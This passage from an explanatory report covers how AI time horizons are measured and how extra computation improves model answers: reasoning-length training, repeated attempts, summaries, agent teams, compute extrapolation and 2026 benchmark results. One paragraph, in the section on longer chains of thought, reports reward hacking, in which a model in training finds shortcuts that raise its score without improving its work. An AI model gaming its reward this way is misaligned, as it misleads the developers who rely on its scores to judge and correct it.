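Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of tasks and curve. According to METR (2026), task selection often makes them uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and can double the 80% horizons. The logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks, which flatten it and push the two horizons apart.

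Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for a model rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rose almost linearly with the logarithm. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the range from 20 to 200 minutes is above 30 minutes, so that increase probably reflects a larger gain in ability than an earlier one from 2 to 20 minutes would have.

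The human times are uncertain even where METR measured them. People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and METR's averages leave out the failures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon of 200 minutes could be anything from about 87 to 460. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which makes the trend more trustworthy than any individual horizon. But the doubling time could also be wrong if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

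"Human time" also depends heavily on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software repairs to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor 200 minutes could take a maintainer between 11 and 40. The models' success rates matched predictions based on the contractors' times. METR therefore advises treating a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project.

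Many users need more than 50% reliability. If the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, a model with a 50% horizon of 200 minutes has an 80% horizon of only 33 to 50 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate.

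Performance on everyday work may be lower still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside the companies. In Faisal's summary, the horizons at 80% success were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam derived those estimates from a separate capability score, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. But METR's tasks are also self-contained and come with clear instructions, while employees' requests often depend on knowledge of earlier work.

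Kwa and colleagues had already rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the surroundings change while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. The November update also includes tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. METR rated the best recent attempts, from models such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

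## How does a model turn more computation into a better answer?

More computation helps a model mainly by giving it chances to find mistakes and try another approach. It can do this within one long chain of thought, in many separate attempts, in a long run with tools and notes, or as a team of agents that divide the work. Each method eventually stops improving the answer, often because the system can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

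### Longer chains of thought

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of DeepSeek's R1, is a well-documented case of a model that came to think for longer through training. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company took a conventional language model and trained it by reinforcement learning alone, without worked solutions to imitate. Each training step had four parts:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, up to a maximum length.
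2. Software rewarded the correct answers. It compared mathematical results with the known solution and ran programs on test cases. A second reward went to answers that kept the reasoning and the final answer in separate, marked places.
3. The software compared each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same question.
4. An update to the parameters made better-than-average answers more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely.

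The comparison in the third part gives each answer a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, leaving the format reward aside. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The training therefore needs questions that the model can already solve occasionally.

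These rewards don't favour long answers, but R1-Zero's answers grew steadily during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It increasingly checked its work and explored other approaches, and at one stage its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

Some of the gain in accuracy probably came from better reasoning per token, since training changed the model as well as the length of its answers. The clearest sign that length mattered is that accuracy and length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, after 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps. At 50 tokens per second, the speed in the earlier example, reaching these limits would take about 11 and 22 minutes.

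*e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains why rewarding a model for correct answers can make its answers longer. Models are often better at checking an answer than at finding one, so a chain of thought that alternates between guesses and checks succeeds more often. Training also makes wrong answers less likely. When a short attempt fails, some of its probability moves to longer attempts, such as ones that check a calculation again.

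The researchers tested the role of checking with a small model and two tasks. In the Countdown game, the model had to combine given numbers into an equation that produces a target result. Such an equation is much easier to check than to find. The model's answers grew longer during training, and it kept improving when its answers could be 8 to 16 times as long as training had allowed. The other task was multiplying long numbers without a calculator, where the model was bad at checking its own work. Sixteen times as much computation raised its accuracy by no more than 2%.

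Setlur and colleagues then trained the same model on a stronger model's multiplications, which included checks of the intermediate steps. After that, reinforcement learning did produce longer answers and gains beyond the training length. The examples may have taught the model more than checking, but the contrast on a single task is good evidence that checking matters.

This kind of training works less well when software cannot check the result. DeepSeek notes that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing. When another model assigns the reward, the model in training may find shortcuts that raise its score without improving its work, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking.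 R1 also sometimes reasoned too long about simple questions.

### Effort settings and token budgets

A reasoning model typically stops thinking when it writes a special token that marks the end of its reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a technique called budget forcing, in which software controls the length of the reasoning by adding or removing this token. If the chain of thought reaches a limit, the software inserts the token and the model moves on to its answer. If the model stops too early, the software replaces the token with "Wait", which encourages the model to look again. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaces "Wait" with a new token and trains only the list of numbers that represents it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

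Effort settings build the control into the model itself. One way to train them is to include the chosen level in the prompt and subtract a price for each token from the reward:

reward = correctness − price × thousands of tokens

In a hypothetical example, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, with a penalty per 1,000 tokens of 0.02 at low effort and 0.001 at high effort. Another 10,000 tokens then lower the reward by 0.2 at low effort, so they raise the expected reward only if they increase the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. At high effort they lower it by 0.01, so the chance has to increase by just over 1 point. By training with both penalties, the same model can learn to write briefly when the label is low effort and at length when it is high effort. A developer can also set a different maximum length for each level or train on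 example answers of different lengths.

A higher reasoning setting doesn't guarantee more thinking or a better result. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) tested how well models understand humour in captions. Alibaba's Qwen Plus rarely used more than 400 tokens, even with a budget of 2,000, but it still generally scored better with larger budgets. OpenAI's reasoning models also generally scored better at higher effort. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse when its budget rose above the minimum of 1,024 tokens, although it seldom used the whole budget. The researchers found this puzzling and did not establish the cause.

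### Repeated attempts

A model can also start again from scratch. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.05 and k = 20, the chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The table shows how it grows for this problem and for a much harder one.

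| Attempts | 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance per attempt | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% chance per attempt | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 63% |

The formula applies to one problem at a time. Suppose a model has a 10% chance on half the problems in a test and no chance on the rest. Its average is 5%, but 20 attempts per problem would solve only about 44% of the test, and no number of attempts would solve more than half. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), the Pythia family of small models solved none of a set of competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

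Brown and colleagues call the share of problems with at least one correct attempt "coverage"; another common name is pass@k. To estimate it, they generate a large number N of attempts at each problem and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate the chance that k attempts drawn from the N include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k of the N − c wrong attempts) ÷ (ways to choose k of all N attempts)

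For example, if 1 of 20 attempts is correct, a random 10 of them have a 50% chance of including it. Averaging this chance over all problems gives the coverage for the whole test.

High coverage is useful only if something can pick out the correct attempt. A proof checker does this automatically for formal proofs. For an ordinary word problem, a common substitute is majority voting, which takes the most frequent final answer. Majority voting raised the AIME score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero from 77.9% to 86.7%.

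Majority voting levels off once there are enough votes to identify the model's most likely answer, because further attempts don't change which answer that is. If a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 30% of the time and various others the rest of the time, the correct answer almost always wins with enough votes. If the 40% and 30% are swapped, the wrong answer almost always wins, even though a single attempt would be right 30% of the time.

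Brown and colleagues saw this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on a set of mathematics problems. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. To select an answer from the attempts, they tried majority voting, a separate model that scored each answer, and a combination of the two. The method that improved most over the same range went from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems correct. The model had produced a correct answer to almost every problem, but the selection methods failed to pick it for more than half of the problems.

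Better checkers could probably recover some of these answers by evaluating the reasoning behind them. When the researchers read 105 chains of thought that led to correct answers on easier problems, they found that more than 90% were sound, so most of those correct answers were not lucky guesses.

A faulty checker creates a different limit. If it accepts every correct answer and wrongly accepts a share f of the others, the chance that an accepted answer is correct is

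p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f)

With f = 5%, an accepted answer is correct about half the time for the 5% problem in the table, but only 2% of the time for the 0.1% problem. More attempts produce more accepted answers, but each one is no more likely to be correct. Even software tests have flaws. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software repairs, had tests that gave inconsistent results. In the programming contest set, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the set listed as correct.

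Separate attempts can run in parallel, but in this simple form, no attempt benefits from what another has found. In a long chain of thought, the model can use its earlier failures. Setlur and colleagues model this as a series of guesses with a check after each. If the checks are perfect and the guesses are independent, the formula for repeated attempts applies here too. If the model can't check its guesses, only a better first guess helps.

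### Tools, notes and summaries

Tools give a model evidence that it can't get by thinking. When a model repairs software, it can run the program, read the error message and change the faulty part. When DeepSeek released R1, the model could not use tools such as search engines or calculators. UK AISI distinguishes tokens that carry out a task from tokens that support planning, reasoning and checking. Long runs with tools need both kinds.

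Checks matter more as a run gets longer. In the earlier example, a model with a 2% chance of error per step had only a 36% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake. Suppose that a tool catches 90% of the errors and the model then repeats the step. Only about 0.2% of steps now go wrong unnoticed, and the chance of completing 50 steps rises to about 90%. At 500 steps, it falls to about 37%. The tool lets the model complete runs ten times as long with about the same reliability, but the errors the tool misses still accumulate.

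Long runs also produce a lot of text. An uninterrupted 200-minute chain of 600,000 tokens fits only into the largest context windows, and the files and test results the model reads also take up space. A scaffold can have the model save its plan and findings in a file, clear most of the earlier text and reload what it needs. It can also have the model summarise its work and continue from the summary.

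*Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to work with such summaries. The model reasons about a problem for a limited number of tokens and writes a summary of one or two paragraphs. The software then discards the reasoning, and the model starts another round with only the problem and the summary. Each new summary also draws on the previous one, so findings can survive for many rounds.

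In one example, the model had to find square numbers that together use each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once and have the smallest possible sum. The first summary gave 1, 9, 25, 36 and 784, which add up to 855, as a candidate answer. In the next round, the model began by checking that answer instead of repeating the whole search.

Wu and colleagues trained the model with a limit of 16,000 tokens. On problems from HMMT, a mathematics contest for high-school students, its accuracy rose from 40% at 16,000 tokens to about 70% at 512,000. At 50 tokens per second, writing time rises from about 5 minutes to 171. Summaries also save computation. Because the computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length, 32 rounds of 16,000 tokens need only about one thirty-second as much as a single chain of 512,000, apart from the small amount used for the summaries.

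The method relies on models being better at continuing from a summary than at solving the problem from the beginning. Wu and colleagues often found this to be true, provided the model followed instructions reliably. But if the summary omits a failed approach, the model may try that approach again. If it records an error as an established result, later rounds may build on the error, and the model would have to find it without the original reasoning, which is gone by then.

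### Several agents

A scaffold can also divide a task among several agents, which are copies of a model, each with its own tools and context window. Typically, a lead agent assigns the parts to other agents and combines the results. The agents can work at the same time, and none needs to fit all the text in its context window. This differs from repeated attempts, where every copy works on the whole problem.

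The part of the work that cannot be divided limits the time saved, a relationship that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Coordination takes further time. Suppose that a single agent would need 200 minutes for a task, of which 40 minutes must happen in sequence and 160 can be shared equally. Suppose also that the lead agent spends 5 minutes briefing each of the others and reading its report, one after another. With n agents sharing the work,

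clock time = 40 + 160/n + 5n minutes

| Agents sharing the work | 1, without coordination | 4 | 6 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time | 200 min | 100 min | 97 min | 130 min |
| Total working time of all agents | 200 min | 220 min | 230 min | 280 min |

In this hypothetical case, four agents halve the wait and use 10% more total working time. With more than six agents, the wait grows again because the lead agent spends more time on coordination than the extra agents save. If every agent had to talk to every other, the number of pairs would rise faster still, from 6 with four agents to 120 with sixteen.

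Some tasks can be divided well among agents, such as searching many documents or testing separate parts of a program. When the steps of a task depend on one another, agents working separately may make incompatible assumptions. Agents also report to the lead agent in summaries, which may omit an important detail.

More agents don't necessarily produce a better answer. Raschka expected GPT-5.6 Sol's "Ultra" setting, which uses four subagents, to score about the same as "Max". Agents can improve quality if they explore different approaches and share what they find. Wu and colleagues describe earlier research in which a model wrote several chains of thought in parallel, then combined them or worked from summaries. They found that their own training helped the small model make better use of various scaffolds.

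### Gains beyond the training length

A model may be able to run for 200 minutes without benefiting from most of that time. If extra thinking helps only up to the lengths the model was trained on, developers must train on very long tasks before they can release a model that benefits from hours of thinking. If it helps beyond those lengths, users can get better results from an existing model by letting it run longer.

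*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, calls continued improvement of this kind "compute extrapolation". The term applies to methods that a model learns in training, such as writing long chains of thought or working in a team of agents. Majority voting added after training doesn't count, because the comparison must use the same method in training and at test time.

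The definition needs a figure for how much computation per task the model used in training. Tillman uses the 99th percentile of training compute, which is the amount N for which 99% of all the computation in training went to tasks that used no more than N each. The maximum would be misleading, because a single unusually long task could raise it enormously while teaching the model very little.

Each task counts toward the percentile in proportion to the computation it uses. Suppose a training run has 1,000 tasks of 10¹⁷ operations each and 10 tasks of 10¹⁹ each. The large tasks make up only 1% of the tasks but half of the computation, so N is 10¹⁹. With a million tasks of 10¹⁷ operations and one of 10²¹, the large task would account for just under 1% of the computation, and N would be 10¹⁷. Tillman considers the exact percentile unimportant and thinks 98% or 99.9% would work about as well.

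Two quantities describe how well a model extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. A model that improves until it has used 20 times N has a ceiling of 20. The slope compares performance beyond N with what the earlier trend would predict. If f is a curve fitted to performance below N, the slope s at a larger amount of computation C satisfies

performance at C = f(N) + s × (f(C) − f(N))

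A slope of 1 means the earlier trend continues unchanged, and a slope of 0 means performance has stayed where it was at N. For example, if a model scores 30% at N and the trend predicts 40% at ten times N, an actual score of 38% gives a slope of 0.8.

The slope depends on the choice of curve. METR (2026) describes two common patterns. In the first, each tenfold increase in spending adds about the same number of points to the score, and in the second, it multiplies the score by about the same factor. If the model in the example scored 20% at a tenth of N, the predicted score at ten times N is 40% under the first pattern and 45% under the second. A score of 38% there gives a slope of 0.8 under the first pattern and about 0.5 under the second. Any score must also flatten as it approaches 100%, whatever the model learned in training.

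Tillman thinks there is "pretty good evidence" that o1 and R1 had little or no compute extrapolation, meaning the ability to keep improving beyond the reasoning lengths used in training. An early reasoning model trained on chains of up to 100,000 tokens would improve up to roughly that length, but extending the chain to a million tokens would not help. Studies of open models support this. Setlur and colleagues tested several on the 2025 AIME with up to 32,000 tokens, about 1.5 to 2 times their training budgets, and found almost no improvement between 16,000 and 32,000.

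Wu and colleagues give two reasons why such models stop improving. During training, an answer that exceeds the length limit earns no reward, so the model learns to finish before the limit even when a problem needs more work. If it does continue, it is extending a text much longer than any it saw in training, and its reasoning often becomes repetitive. R1-Zero's accuracy jumped when DeepSeek allowed longer answers in training, which fits this explanation.

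Later methods have extended the range, at least for small models and contest mathematics:

| Models or method | Largest tested multiple of the training budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open models tested by Setlur and colleagues | 1.5–2 | Almost no further gain |
| e3 (Setlur and colleagues) | 2 | Still improving |
| Earlier methods described by Wu and colleagues | About 3–4 | Gains usually end there |
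| *Reasoning Cache* (Wu and colleagues) | 32 | Large gain |

These multiples use the maximum length in training, which is at least as large as the 99th percentile, so Tillman's measure could give higher figures. The multiple of 32 needs more caution because Wu and colleagues stored summaries during training and had the model continue from them. The model therefore practised later stages of long runs, even though each piece of reasoning was short. If N counted all the rounds behind a summary, the multiple would be smaller.

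According to Tillman, AI companies have begun to master compute extrapolation only since about late 2025, and perhaps only in some fields. Extrapolation should be easier in mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognise partial progress, than in fields where progress is hard to judge. This is consistent with the Countdown and multiplication experiments, where the gains depended on the model's ability to check its work. Tillman expects better management of context and larger teams of agents to raise both the ceiling and the slope. Tillman also suggests that in many cases there may be no absolute ceiling, or that it may lie between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times N. None of the multiples in the table are close to that range.

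Outsiders can test the claim properly only when a developer publishes how long the training tasks were. R1 is a good candidate because its parameters are public and DeepSeek disclosed a limit of 32,768 tokens for the first stage of its reinforcement learning. For most commercial models, as Tillman acknowledges, outsiders don't know how much computation each training task used. If such a model keeps improving up to a million tokens, it may have trained on tasks of 100,000 tokens and have a ceiling of at least 10, or trained on tasks of a million tokens and not be extrapolating at all. A plot of score against computation would look the same in both cases.

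Either better compute extrapolation or longer training tasks could explain the evidence from commercial models. MIRI found that the largest useful token budget has grown over time, and UK AISI found that newer models benefit disproportionately from extra computation. METR also sees some reason to think that new models can reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any expense. To separate the two explanations, a company would have to publish the distribution of computation per task in training, along with its model's results at much larger budgets.

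## How much better do answers get with more computation?

Each tenfold increase in computation tends to raise a model's score by a similar number of percentage points, until the score levels off. In the broadest study of 2026, using ten times the usual computation added about 12 points on very hard mathematics problems, while using 600 times as much as usual added almost nothing on medical questions. Gains are usually largest on tasks where a model can check its own work.

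### The 2024 curve and its logarithmic axis

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published a performance-compute curve, a plot of the model's score against the computation it could use. The score was accuracy on the AIME mathematics contest, and the points lay close to a straight line. But the horizontal axis was logarithmic, so equal distances along it stood for equal multiples of computation. As ARC Prize explained, accuracy rose linearly while computation rose exponentially:

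score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(computation)

Here b is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in computation. OpenAI left the numbers off the computation axis, so outsiders could not work out b.

The philosopher Toby Ord objected in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that this kind of chart makes poor returns look healthy. Suppose that a model scores 40% at a cost of $1 per task and gains 10 points from each tenfold increase:

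| Score | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per task | $1 | $10 | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |

Each additional percentage point multiplies the cost by about 1.26 (10^0.1). Going from 40% to 41% costs an extra 26 cents, and going from 79% to 80% costs an extra $2,057.

Computing needs that grow this way are typical of brute force. Ord pointed out that repeated attempts in *Large Language Monkeys* also produced nearly straight lines on a logarithmic axis, at least between scores of about 20% and 80%. He guessed that o1 did better than brute force, but the published curve wasn't enough to confirm it.

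Ord's other example was o3, which scored 88% on ARC Prize's puzzles at its highest setting, compared with 32% for o1. That setting used over 1,000 times as much computation as o1's lowest one and cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for $3. Ord assumed that costs fall fourfold a year, so a thousandfold reduction would take about five years. Epoch AI has reported rates of 9 to 900 times a year, which would shorten this to between one year and a little over three.

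For Ord, a curve that merely shifts towards lower costs is modest progress. A steeper slope or a higher plateau would be more impressive.

### Are logarithmic returns really so poor?

Ryan Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that a model may use more computation simply because it is doing a larger task, just as a person paid by the hour costs twice as much for a job that takes twice as long. He expects a model's computation to grow in proportion to the length of the task up to some point, beyond which extra computation helps less and less. More capable models reach that point at longer tasks.

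In a February 2026 comment on the essay, Ord agreed that this range should be treated separately and thought the data looked even better than Greenblatt had suggested. Some models' time horizons appeared, by eye, to grow as the fifth power of computation or faster. At the fifth power, doubling the computation would let a model do tasks 32 times as long. Such growth is presumably possible only over a narrow range of small budgets.

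A benchmark can produce a logarithmic curve even if the model uses a reasonable number of tokens on every task. Suppose that a quarter of the tasks need 10,000 tokens each, a quarter need 100,000, a quarter need 1 million and a quarter need 10 million. Each tenfold increase in the token budget, from 10,000 up to 10 million, then adds 25 percentage points to the score. On a logarithmic axis, the scores form a straight line because the tasks differ so much in size, not because the model gets less out of each token.

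Another reply is that some answers are worth far more than others. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests that a $100,000 query might solve an open research problem when a $100 query can't, though its author was unsure whether such thresholds exist. They evidently exist in mathematics, and at lower prices. Leech and colleagues estimate that the average result in OpenAI's October 2026 release cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computation.

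*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes a related point about long tasks. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with 50% success is

H = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

At 99% accuracy per step, H is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. Raising accuracy per step by 0.9 percentage points therefore makes the feasible task about ten times as long. The formula is only a rough guide, because real models correct some mistakes and their accuracy per step changes during a long task.

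### What larger budgets added in 2026

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Most of the researchers work at UK AISI. They used five benchmarks:

- FrontierMath, with 12 of its public problems
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has expert questions from many fields
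- TerminalBench, which tests work on a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of software repairs
- HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, from which they took only hard cases

Each model made ten runs at every task, with a limit of 5 million to 30 million tokens per run. It could revise and resubmit its answer up to 999 times. In five runs the software reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other five it only confirmed that the answer was saved. When the text grew beyond 130,000 tokens, a summary replaced the earlier part.

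The limits count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, so they don't convert directly into minutes of writing.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
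| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget. The raw gain on TerminalBench looks small only because the largest budget was 37% above the usual one, and all six models were still improving when they reached that limit. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual budget.

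Gains differ widely between models. McFadyen and colleagues report an average gain of 11.7 ± 11.0 points on FrontierMath and 11.9 ± 10.4 on HLE. There were only 12 FrontierMath problems, so each is worth more than 8 points, and the newer models may have seen some of the public problems in training.

The scoring method also affects the curves. A run counts as a success from the moment the model submits a correct answer, even if it later replaces that answer with a wrong one, so the curves can't fall or show harm from thinking too long. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer in runs without feedback, scores dropped on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models reached good answers and then made them worse.

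Few runs used their whole budget. The software stopped a run when three or more answers in a row were the same in substance, which ended 94% of the FrontierMath runs without feedback and 98% of those on HLE. Many of the plateaus therefore reflect models repeating an answer rather than running out of tokens.

### Is the "25%" gain in percentage points?

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which describes the same work for a wider audience, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks. On HLE, the gain was about 22% up to 5 million tokens. UK AISI doesn't specify whether these are relative increases or percentage points.

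The 22% gain on HLE above 1 million tokens is almost certainly a relative increase, not 22 percentage points, because McFadyen and colleagues found an average gain of only 11.9 points over the whole range from 64,000 to 5 million tokens. The average final score was about 42%, so a relative increase of 22% would mean a rise from about 34%, or 7.5 points.

If the software figure is also relative, the average score rose from about 53% to 66%, a gain of 13 points. That is still large for a single tenfold increase, but only about half the 25 points a reader might expect from "25%". These calculations assume that the averages in both accounts cover the same models.

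### Longer tasks need more tokens

In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), UK AISI and the security company Irregular reported that each doubling of the token budget raised scores on cybersecurity tasks by about the same number of points. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. An average run at the higher limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

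The cost per success first fell and then rose as the budget grew. Almost every run fails when the budget is very small, so each success is expensive. With a very large budget, much of the money goes to runs in which the model has already made a mistake it can't recover from.

UK AISI also compared the human length of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks with the fewest tokens that any model had needed to solve each one. The relationship was roughly a power law:

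tokens needed ∝ (human time)ᵏ, with k between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needed between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens, which supports Greenblatt's idea of a proportional range. This also helps explain why performance rises smoothly with computation, since each increase in the token budget lets the model complete some longer tasks.

AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These increases are larger than the power law predicts. Under the power law, an hour-long task should need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but the rule of thumb implies about 1,000 times as many. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, needed at least 30 million tokens. At a rate of 30 million tokens per 20 hours,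 a 40-hour week would need 60 million tokens rather than billions.

Solving a task reliably takes more tokens than the shortest successful attempt. Raising the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, lengthened the 80% time horizon of the best models on cybersecurity tasks about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to 14. If the same relationship held at other budgets, ten times the tokens would multiply the horizon by about 4.5, and going from 20 minutes to 200 would take about 35 times the tokens. Better models can achieve the same rise with far fewer tokens.

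### Do newer models gain more?

UK AISI concludes that newer models benefit disproportionately from extra computation, but the detailed results support this on about half of the benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues ranked models by release date and by how steeply their scores rose after they began to solve tasks, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. On this measure, 1 means that every newer model had a steeper curve than every older one, and 0 means no relationship.

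| Benchmark | Release date and steepness | Release date and score at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| Short cybersecurity challenges | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| FrontierMath | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| TerminalBench | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| HLE | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| HealthBench | −0.07 | 0.07 |

On the first three benchmarks, newer models show both improvements Ord asked for, a steeper slope and a higher score at large budgets. On HLE, they score higher without a steeper slope. The cybersecurity row covers ten models and the others only six, so small differences between the values mean little. According to UK AISI, newer models also do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

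Most of the progress came from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. Newer models also used fewer tokens on some benchmarks. The researchers' statistical model implies that the newest AI model needed about 75% fewer output tokens than the oldest to solve a short cybersecurity challenge of average difficulty, but only 19% fewer on SWE-Bench Pro. There was no clear reduction on FrontierMath or HLE.

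Training can help a model make better use of tokens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares versions of one model on software tasks at several stages of reinforcement learning. Later versions reached the same scores with fewer tokens, and their scores kept rising up to larger token budgets.

The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. In UK AISI's tests, time horizons grew about 60% faster over the past year at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one.

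### Scores over hours of work

Most studies measure computation in tokens. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's research group Seed, instead plots scores against clock time, which is what 20 or 200 minutes of thinking literally refers to. It has 134 tasks, including scientific problems, large software projects and games, that take human experts an average of 57 hours. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each made three 12-hour attempts at every task.

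The average scores followed an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic time axis:

S(t) = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S_max is the highest score the model would reach, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of S_max, and β determines how sharply the score rises. In a hypothetical case with t_mid = 200 minutes and β = 1, a model reaches 9% of S_max after 20 minutes, 50% after 200 and 91% after 2,000, so another tenfold increase in time could add at most 9% of S_max.

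The curve fitted the data better than a straight line did, with a typical error of 0.39 points compared with 0.72. When it was fitted to only the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the remaining 5.5 with a typical error of less than one point. The results followed the same shape of curve over 72 hours in a smaller test with 18 tasks and two models.

This regularity appears only in the averages. On single tasks, models often made no progress for hours and then improved suddenly. *EdgeBench* counts the best score so far, so its curves can't fall. It also selected tasks that give detailed feedback and that no current model could finish, which favours long runs.

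### One long run or several shorter ones?

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that had the same total token budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Using ten runs raised the share of tasks solved from 42% to 61% on HLE, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath and from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. Someone who can't tell which of the ten answers is correct would gain less.

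Splitting a token budget across several short runs helps only if each run is long enough to make progress. On HLE, ten runs did better than one once the total passed about 219,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the total had to reach 9 million to 10 million tokens. Newer models benefited less from splitting, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved fewer FrontierMath problems with ten short runs than with one long one.

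Dividing agents into several teams can produce better answers than running them separately or as one large team. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter model a budget of 100 agents on 12 long tasks, such as formal proofs and code for graphics chips, where software could score every attempt. Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and beat one team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried it. Agents in a team produce better work on average than agents working alone, while running several teams gives more chances of an unusually good result.

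### The Erdős unit-distance problem

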